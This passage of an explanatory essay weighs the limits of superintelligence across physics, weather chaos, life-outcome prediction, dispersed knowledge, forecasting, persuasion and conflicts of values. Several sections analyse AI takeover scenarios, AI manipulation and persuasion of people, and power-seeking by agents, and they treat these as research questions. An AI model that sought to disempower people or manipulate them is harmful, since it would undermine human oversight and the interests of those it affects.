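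Several simpler theories also explain the fall. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's explanation, the system would have to suppose there was an object out of view about 10^25 times as massive as the apple. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even subtler. It included a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, found through long and precise observation, and the bending of starlight near the Sun, seen during an eclipse. titotal adds that the apple and the grass in his illustrations are computer graphics, so neither theory of gravity affected how they looked.

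titotal's interpretation is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, as he partly acknowledges. Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be under consideration. For a Solomonoff learner this is almost certainly true before it sees a single frame, because it gives some weight to every computable theory. If the program for general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than one for "things fall with constant acceleration", it starts with 2^−1000 times as much weight. The ratio stays the same as long as the two theories predict the same pixels.

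A single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits, far more than anyone needs to write down Einstein's equations, so the quantity of data is not the obstacle. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with, and that a new bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that even the tiniest correlation is informative to a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

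He could also point out that apples of different masses fall at the same rate, and that a person in a closed, accelerating spaceship would see the same thing. Einstein took this equivalence as a starting point for general relativity. But a system could not derive the whole theory from it alone, because it does not determine how much a given mass curves space and time.

Yudkowsky's story supports titotal's claim that observations are needed. After years of studying the first picture, the physicists still have two rival theories, and they can choose between them only when the second picture arrives. They have to revise their laws of motion when they see the third.

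Both writers describe an extreme case, and titotal accepts that a real system would have much more than a few frames to work with. A superintelligence would know all of published physics, but it would face a similar difficulty in choosing between theories of quantum gravity, for example. Several of these theories agree with every experiment so far and differ mainly under conditions that no laboratory can produce.

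### The abstraction barrier

A system might also have the right data but lack the concepts to make sense of it. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, calls this the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues describe his hypothesis that systems that learn mainly from human writing may be confined to human concepts. They could use superhuman speed and memory to combine those concepts but might not form fundamentally new ones.

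Lerchner's reasons are partly philosophical. He argues that computation manipulates symbols, and that only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality in the first place. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) summarises his objection as the claim that computational systems often presuppose the abstractions they are supposed to generate.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

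This seems plausible, but it does not separate missing concepts from missing data. People who lived before Newton also lacked precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of the light from hot objects, so they could hardly have reached relativity or quantum theory. Newton started without the concept of universal gravitation and derived it with the help of Kepler's laws, which were in earlier texts. A better test would use a discovery that required new concepts but no new observations. For instance, researchers could train a model only on mathematics from before 1800 and see whether it could develop non-Euclidean geometry.

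*Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) claims to have found experimental evidence for the barrier. It reports that two common types of image-recognition network classified specially constructed images accurately when the images were small, but that their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, beyond a critical size. This shows that those networks failed at that task at the larger sizes tested, but it is weak evidence about whether AI systems in general can form concepts.

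DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is evidence against a strict version of the barrier. In 2017 it learned to play Go far better than any person without studying human games. But its designers gave it the rules and the board, whereas a scientist has to work out which features of the world matter.

Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question. They suggest that learning through interaction with the world might overcome it, and that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if no single one did. New concepts would also need testing against reality, so the pace of experiments might limit progress.

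### Better predictions through self-improvement

A system that could not reach an answer might try to redesign itself. Bostrom considers it possible that an AI could improve its own intelligence repeatedly, each improvement making the next one easier. He models the speed of this process as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If O grows in proportion to I and R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if R also rises steadily with I, growth approaches a constant rate instead.

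He then argues that prediction, which is an essential part of intelligence, is hard to improve through self-modification alone. His ideal reasoner uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities, and it can make better predictions in four ways:

1. It can calculate the update more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
2. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
3. It can start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without evidence.
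4. It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

If 50 of 100 patients in a clinical trial recover, the estimated recovery rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. Without other information, a perfect reasoner would be about as uncertain as a competent statistician. To reduce the error to half a point, it would need data from about 10,000 patients.

Benthall's argument is much less convincing as a reason to dismiss rapid self-improvement. Accuracy and speed have limits, but that doesn't show that any system is near them. Chess programs improved enormously while still far from their own limit, perfect play. Steady improvement could also take a system far beyond human ability if it were fast enough.

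Benthall's claim about priors applies to an ideal reasoner that already considers every hypothesis. A real system could improve without new data by thinking of a hypothesis it had overlooked, as Swanson did. Benthall's model also leaves out the world in which the system would look for data and hardware, so it cannot show how hard they would be to get. He accepts that the argument is not decisive. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that once a system has extracted everything useful from its data, further redesign will not improve its predictions.

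### What new experiments could add

Many questions can be settled only by experiment, even when a system is good at generating answers. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models designed proteins for 15 targets with little human involvement. The company's own figures show that more than 20% of the designs succeeded overall, but the success rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. If the models could have reliably predicted which designs would fail, they presumably would not have submitted them.

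Greater intelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed to find the right explanation. If exactly one of 1,000 possible explanations is true, testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but someone who can design each test to rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only ten. With a suitable design, all ten could run at the same time, so the project would take no longer than the slowest test. Real results are noisy, and a single test seldom rules out half of the possibilities. Still, a superintelligence might learn much more than people do from the same laboratory budget.

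For some questions, nobody can run a decisive experiment. Dominitz and Manski give the example of climate models. There is only one climate history to learn from, and several models fit it reasonably well but give different forecasts. In 2021 Manski and two colleagues proposed that governments choose the policy whose greatest regret across the models is smallest, rather than pick one model.

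## Predicting weather, lives and societies

Experiments can reveal how something works, but a planner also needs to know what it will do next. A superintelligence that knew every relevant law might still be unable to predict when a storm will hit a city, how a particular child will do at school, or how voters will react to a new tax.

### How quickly errors grow

In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially, and the prediction horizon is roughly

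$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Here δ is the error in the initial measurements, Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Errors double in a time of (ln 2)/λ.

Suppose a temperature forecast is useful as long as it is within 4°C, the initial error is 0.1°C, and errors double every two days. Then λ is about 0.35 per day and the horizon is between ten and eleven days. Each halving of the initial error adds only one doubling time, as the climate science website RealClimate (2008) points out. Instruments a million times as accurate would therefore add about twenty doublings, or forty days. To forecast a whole year ahead, the instruments would have to be about 10^53 times as accurate.

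### Lorenz's finite horizon

The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this assumption implies. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains his reasoning. Errors in the position and strength of large weather systems double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in eddies smaller than clouds double faster still. These small errors then spread to larger scales. Better measurement removes the slow-growing errors first, so the errors that remain are the ones that grow fastest.

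In Palmer's example, a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast large weather systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller features. If errors in those features grow twice as fast, this adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

$$7\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\dots\right)=14 \text{ days}$$

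Making the boxes a million times narrower would therefore add slightly less than seven days. Forecasting beyond 14 days would require initial measurements with no error, which no real instrument can provide. In Lorenz's own model, the limit was about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

It is less certain that the real atmosphere behaves this way. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. *The real butterfly effect* (2014), by Palmer, Andreas Döring and Gregory Seregin, had argued that simulations and past weather forecasts support the idea, but that the effect comes and goes. Forecasters can often tell when it is strong by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points and seeing how far they spread.

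According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a type of turbulence that doesn't suit it. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng also argue that a butterfly in Brazil could not cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between air molecules would damp out such a tiny disturbance. But forecasters deal with errors much larger than a butterfly's disturbance, and this second objection doesn't address those.

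The limit also depends on what the forecast is about. *Living with the butterfly effect* notes that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004. A forecaster may have good reason to expect a warm month without knowing whether it will rain on the 20th.

### Machine-learning forecasts beyond two weeks

In 2025 two atmospheric scientists challenged the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They took 732 dates and times in 2020 and looked for starting conditions that would have produced better forecasts:

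1. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state.
2. They compared it with what the weather went on to do.
3. They adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times.

This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and always by at least 77%. In a smaller set of 61 cases, calculated with more precision, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

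The method needs to know the outcome, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such starting conditions in real time. They claim only that the conditions exist, and take this as evidence that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather.

But the adjustments might have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting errors in the data. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

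Vonich and Hakim's later experiments strengthened this doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers reduced the ten-day error by 86%, as much as changing the starting conditions had. Since either adjustment could produce the improvement, a good fit did not show which error it had corrected. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows the atmosphere can be predicted further ahead than previously thought, because some of the improvement may come from overfitting to the details of one particular month.

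GraphCast may also be a poor tool for measuring this limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models, and attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. In the one-hour version, errors grew much more like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

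Leaving out detail can therefore improve a forecast of large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records, but today's AI models learned to do it from about 40 years. The estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day like today, and neural networks learn in a different way. A superintelligence might likewise get around some limits that now look fundamental, but the evidence so far does not show that anyone can forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead.

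### Steering and preparing instead of predicting

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to question the common assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. The essay, which introduces an investigation by the research group AI Impacts, considers a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power and memory but still has to obey the laws of physics.

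A task can leave little room to improve on people either because it is so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos makes many forecasts hard in the second way. Better instruments can reduce some of the uncertainty about a system's starting state, but heat and quantum effects set a minimum, and chaos can amplify even atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects visible events.

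The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular July day ten years from now, but a likely range is easy to give. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson think the argument may extend to people. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, although it is not known whether the brain as a whole does. They suggest that a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people if chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable.

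Critics of the essay reply that prediction is only one way to get a result. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for a whole game, but can keep it where the next shot is manageable. Similarly, if an error doubles every two days but a controller can reset it to one unit each day, it never exceeds about 1.4 units. Without corrections, it would grow from one unit to about a million in forty days.

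Steering a chaotic system can even take less energy, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA redirected ISEE-3, a spacecraft that had been studying the solar wind, to the comet Giacobini–Zinner. The craft had little fuel, but its controllers got it there with small engine burns and several close passes by the Moon, where a slight change of course has a large effect later.

Steering works only while the controller can keep observing and acting. It is harder when someone else opposes the controller or acts at random. If a general tosses a fair coin to choose between two roads, no intelligence can expect to guess correctly more than half the time. But an enemy with enough troops can guard both roads, so it doesn't need to guess. Likewise, a city with a high enough flood barrier doesn't need to know when the next great storm will come.

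Another reply is that a ceiling on performance at some tasks is little evidence of a ceiling at others. One critic imagines a system that could do the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed. It might be no better than a weather service at forecasting rain two months ahead, but it would be far better than humanity at engineering and research.

Heninger and Johnson say that many tasks leave ample room for better-than-human performance, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Their argument still counts against any plan that depends on a long series of exact forecasts about a chaotic system, but a capable planner would presumably notice this and choose a different plan.

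### Predicting individual lives

Lives are hard to predict for reasons that may have little to do with chaos. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families with a child born around 2000. Researchers had collected almost 13,000 variables in total, at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine.

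The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family suffered material hardship, and whether it had been evicted. The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used modern machine learning.

The organisers scored each entry by how much it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect entry would score 1, and predicting the average would score 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had ignored all the data about the family. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables.

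The 160 teams extracted little from this data, but a superintelligence might have extracted more. With 13,000 variables and only about 2,000 families to learn from, useful patterns can be hard to distinguish from coincidence. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues followed up the challenge by interviewing 40 of the families. They concluded that some of the error came from having so few cases to learn from, and the rest from things the data did not contain, such as events after the age of nine. A more intelligent system could reduce the first kind of error, but would need different data to reduce the second.

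Later methods have had some success with richer data, though on a different task. Savcisens and colleagues (2023) trained a model called life2vec on Danish government records of millions of people's jobs, incomes and medical diagnoses. They tested it on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within the following four years. It reportedly identified who died with about 78% accuracy, better than the methods they compared it with.

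That figure would be less impressive in the general population, where few people of that age die within four years. If 2% die, and the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive, only about one in fifteen of the people predicted to die will do so. The result also doesn't show whether a newer method could beat the scores in the Fragile Families Challenge, because it concerns a different outcome in a different country.

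Groups are far easier to predict than individuals. If each of a million people has an independent 2% chance of dying, an insurer can expect 20,000 deaths and will seldom be wrong by more than 300. A government can often use such totals to plan a pension system or a vaccination programme without knowing what will happen to any particular person.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Some of the information needed to run an economy is not in any data set. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails for this reason. A shipper knows which boats are leaving half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and people often can't put it fully into words. Prices let others use it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere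 use less tin without needing to know about the mine.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applies this argument to superintelligence in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from chess. A chess program has the full rules and the position of every piece, so more computing power makes it stronger. Lee argues that in most other work, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power, and that one kind of knowledge can't replace another, just as knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket.

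Much of this knowledge is in people's heads or companies' private databases. Lee therefore expects many AI systems with different strengths, each built by or with the organisations that have the relevant knowledge. He accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task, but doubts that a single system would do so quickly enough to take over the world.

Lee also stresses trial and error. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and Lee thinks inventing the tiny self-copying machines in Bostrom's takeover scenario would require years of similar work. Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could choose a design that is likely to work even if some measurements are slightly wrong, much as toy bricks click together without anyone measuring them. This is the same idea as building a high flood barrier. Such a design would need fewer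 tests, but the designer would still have to know which uncertainties it has to tolerate.

Lee's claim that progress would level off near the frontier of human knowledge now looks too strong, at least for mathematics. OpenAI's AI-generated manuscripts include new mathematical results with proofs in Lean, and these results required no new observations. His argument is more convincing for business and war, where a system has to find out what others know and intend.

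Even there, dispersed knowledge may be brought together. If millions of companies use copies of one AI system for their daily work, those copies could learn about the boats and machines directly and share what they learn if their owners allowed it. People also don't always need to put their knowledge into words for a system to learn it. Programmers never managed to write down good rules for recognising a face, but neural networks learned to recognise faces from examples.

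Incentives are a more lasting obstacle. A factory owner who expects a planner to set quotas has a reason to understate what the factory can produce. A superintelligence might detect many such lies, but it would need evidence other than the owner's word. Some facts also don't exist until people act. Someone who has never seen a product may not know what they would pay for it, so asking better questions would not necessarily help.

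### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A storm takes no notice of the weather forecast, but people do react to forecasts about themselves. Suppose 80% of a city's drivers plan to cross a certain bridge tomorrow, and a traffic service publishes a forecast. Each percentage point in the forecast puts off 0.6% of all drivers, so the actual share is

$$80-0.6f$$

where *f* is the published forecast in per cent. If the service publishes 80%, only 32% use the bridge. If it publishes 50%, exactly 50% do, and the forecast is correct.

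In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct public forecast of this kind exists as long as people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, but need not exist if the reaction jumps. A driver determined to do the opposite of whatever the service announces will make every announcement wrong, just as program D makes any program's prediction of whether D will halt wrong. The service could still predict that driver correctly if it did not announce the forecast.

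Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a rumour can ruin a sound bank. If a trusted forecaster announces that the bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and it fails, but if the forecaster announces that it is safe, they leave their money there and it survives. Both forecasts would come true, so the forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy alone.

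The more people defer to a superintelligence, the more often its forecasts would have this effect. It could then have a perfect record because people believed it, rather than because it understood the economy. A warning can instead make its own forecast wrong. If a city evacuates because a system predicts that a flood will kill thousands, and nobody dies, the prediction was wrong but the warning may have saved those lives. In such cases, a forecaster should state what it expects under each response, such as the number of deaths with and without an evacuation. The city can later check only the figure for the response it chose.

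### AI against expert forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. They reasoned that some tasks contain so much unavoidable error that skilled people may already be close to the best possible performance.

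Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A perfect score of 0 is usually impossible. If all the evidence available to anyone gives each event a 90% chance, the best forecaster will say 90% and can expect a score of 0.09.

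ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's trend line projected that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

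Stronger evidence against the prediction came in 2026, when an AI system won one of the seasonal cups run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Over a few months, entrants all forecast the same real events before the outcomes are known.

However, the cup doesn't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because its questions are not all geopolitical and its entrants are mostly individuals, not trained teams with tools. The result of a single season also depends partly on luck, since someone has to win even if the leading entrants are equally good. Several wins in a row, or a clear lead over a trained team on hundreds of political questions, would be more convincing. Neither the cup nor ForecastBench tests forecasts for decades ahead.

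A narrow win would also be compatible with their reasoning about unavoidable error. If the best possible score on a set of questions were 0.07, even a superintelligence could beat superforecasters who scored 0.081 by only 0.011. Nobody knows the best possible score, but an AI system that scored 0.04 on the same questions would show that the superforecasters had been far from it.

Even a small advantage can be valuable to someone who can use it often. A gambler with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet will almost certainly be ahead after 10,000 bets. A small advantage would therefore help a superintelligence more in financial markets than in a war it could fight only once.

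### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence on persuasion is harder to reconcile with the idea that trained people are near the limit of possible performance. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

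The donations make this a test of behaviour as well as opinion. But giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interest, since many donors are glad they gave. To test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, researchers would have to see whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to do something they would regret, such as taking out a ruinous loan. That experiment would be hard to run ethically. A victim outside the laboratory might also have time to think and friends to consult.

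The result weakens Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that unpredictable brains would protect people from manipulation. Suppose a canvasser persuades 10 people in 100 and an AI system persuades 30. The system might be unable to predict which 30 will agree or what any of them will do next week, but it would still raise three times as much money if the average donation were the same. Precise, long-term control of one person would require much more, and these experiments did not test it.

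## Questions on which values conflict

People who expect the same storms can still disagree about whether their city should build a flood barrier if they differ on how much to spend on protecting their great-grandchildren. A city council divided in this way still has to reach a decision. A superintelligence could resolve many disputes about facts, but whether it could resolve disputes about values depends partly on whether those disputes have correct answers.

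### Facts and values in one decision

Suppose the barrier costs $1 billion now and will prevent $10 billion of damage in 100 years. To compare the two sums, economists use a discount rate, which reduces a future benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. A standard formula, based on work by Frank Ramsey in 1928, is

$$r=\delta+\eta g$$

Here *g* is the yearly growth of income per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The rate at which people's welfare counts for less simply because they live later is δ. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a much lower δ than William Nordhaus's climate model, published soon afterwards.

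| Assumptions | δ | η | *g* | Discount rate | Value today of preventing the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $2.5 billion |
| Nordhaus's | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $47 million |
| Nordhaus's δ and η, Stern's growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $180 million |

The barrier is well worth building on Stern's assumptions but a waste of money on Nordhaus's. Part of the gap is a factual disagreement about growth, which a superintelligence might forecast better than economists do. But if both sides accepted Stern's growth figure, the gap would only shrink from a factor of 53 to a factor of 14, and they would still disagree about whether to build the barrier.

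No measurement shows how much the welfare of someone born in 2100 ought to count. Nordhaus chose values that matched the returns people earn on investments. Those returns show how people treat the future, but Stern could accept that evidence and still think people treat the future badly.

Many disputes that look moral are largely factual. *Convergence and Compromise* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better forecasts could end that disagreement, but not one between people who expect the same consequences and judge them differently.

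### Combining people's preferences

A council also needs a way to turn its members' opinions into one decision. Suppose it has three members and three options: a high barrier (A), a low barrier (B), or waiting ten years (C).

- Maya wants as much protection as possible and ranks them A, B, C.
- Omar thinks a low barrier is the best value and would rather wait than pay for a high one. He ranks them B, C, A.
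- Lena wants to wait for better technology, but thinks a low barrier would soon need replacing. She ranks them C, A, B.

By two votes to one, the council prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever option it chooses, a majority would rather have another. If it votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins and the council waits. If it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins and it builds the high barrier. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and they can arise even if every voter is perfectly informed.

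In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options, no rule for combining their rankings into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | The price of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted preferences | The rule works whatever rankings people have. | The rule may fail when people's preferences do not fit the expected pattern. |
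| A consistent, complete ranking | The group ranks every pair of options, without cycles. | The group may have no best option, or be unable to compare some options. |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. | The group may reject something that everyone prefers. |
| Independence | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. | Adding or removing a losing option can change the winner. |
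| No dictator | No one person's preferences always prevail. | One person decides. |

Giving up unrestricted preferences is often reasonable. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles if the options can be arranged along a line, such as barriers ordered by height, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Lena's ranking breaks this pattern because she prefers both extremes to the low barrier. If she ranked the low barrier second, it would beat both alternatives.

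Many voting methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and the group awards two points for a first place and one for a second. B wins with seven points to A's six. If C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) considers Arrow's theorem less of a problem for AI, partly because an AI system might be able to compare how strongly different people feel. The theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If the council members instead scored each option out of 10, their scores could also show how strongly they feel.

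| | High barrier | Low barrier | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Lena | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 15 |

The low barrier now wins. But if Lena's feelings are twice as strong as the others', her scores should arguably count double, in which case waiting wins with 25 points. A superintelligence might measure feelings far better than a questionnaire, but the council would still have to decide whether people with stronger feelings should have more influence, which is a dispute about values.

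### A conflict among four moral principles

The barrier may also affect how many people live in the city in 2100, and comparing populations of different sizes is one of the hardest problems in ethics. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems about it. Eckersley presents a simple one, which shows that no complete and consistent ranking of populations can satisfy four conditions:

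- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any well-off group, there is some larger, badly-off group such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both to have the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two.
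- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

For the proof, suppose any welfare level above 0 makes a life worth living, and the population in the quality condition is 1,000 people at level 90.

1. Raise these people to 91 and add a million people at level 1. By dominance addition, the result is no worse.
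2. Put all 1,001,000 people at level 2 instead. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good, provided the added group is large enough. (If a million is too few, a larger number will do.)
3. Raise everyone to level 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

The final population is therefore better than the original 1,000 people. But everyone in it has very low welfare, so the quality condition implies that it is not better.

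No ranking avoids this contradiction, so a superintelligence would have to give up one of the conditions, and philosophers disagree about which. Some reject the quality condition and accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into an AI system while people are so uncertain and divided.

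He also argues that learning values from people would not help. Even if a system observed millions of human choices, any complete ranking of outcomes it built from them would violate at least one of the conditions.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A ranking need not be complete. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose the council could build a sea wall that saves a medieval quarter or restore a marsh that shelters rare birds, and after long thought neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, making the wall $1,000 cheaper would make it the better option, but many people would still find the choice just as hard. Chang concludes that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

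Chang's critics reply that one option may be better without anyone knowing it, or that "better" is a vague word. A superintelligence might discover which option is better if people are merely ignorant of it. But if Chang is right, there is no best option to discover, and a planner can at most choose one that no alternative beats.

Ordinary decisions involve many such comparisons. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, imagines a buyer who judges a product by 24 criteria, including safety, price and sustainability. Even if someone could score the product on each criterion, nothing determines whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. Heylighen concludes that no algorithm could calculate the value of each option precisely and objectively. Buyers can still make good choices, since a product that is worse than another on all 24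 criteria is clearly worse.

Eckersley proposes that AI systems in high-stakes settings should represent this kind of uncertainty explicitly, for example by classifying some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. In the population example, a system would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because accepting any three would determine the fourth in the direction that the remaining condition forbids.

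The other way is to give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 25% or more. For a cycle of *n* conditions, at least one is 1/*n* or more.

Such a system could act when one option was clearly better and otherwise ask people to decide, which seems sensible when they have time to answer. But postponing the barrier is also a choice, and the council the system would ask has already failed to agree.

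Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose goals are open-ended and certain would almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain goals would try to disempower only those who probably threatened a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. An agent unsure of its goals might still seek money and influence, since both would help with most of the goals it considered possible.

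### Letting the system work out what to value

If people cannot agree on what to value, they could ask a superintelligence to work it out. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for this form of indirect normativity. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

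Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where their predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky names three problems it would have to watch for:

- Spread: the prediction might be uncertain because a person could develop in different ways.
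- Muddle: a person's wishes might contradict each other.
- Distance: the predicted wish might be hard or impossible to explain to the person today.

The proposal is deliberately cautious. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this would justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely or ask its programmers for help.

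CEV still has to combine conflicting preferences. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so the AI has to compare how strongly people feel, as the council did with its scores. Yudkowsky offered no formula for this. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he soon considered the 2004 text obsolete, partly because it treated a starting procedure for an AI as a description of a good world to live in.

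Bostrom discusses a more ambitious instruction, "moral rightness", in *Superintelligence*. The AI would do whatever is morally right, using its understanding of language to work out what people mean by those words. If it found no suitable moral truths, it would follow CEV instead or shut itself down.

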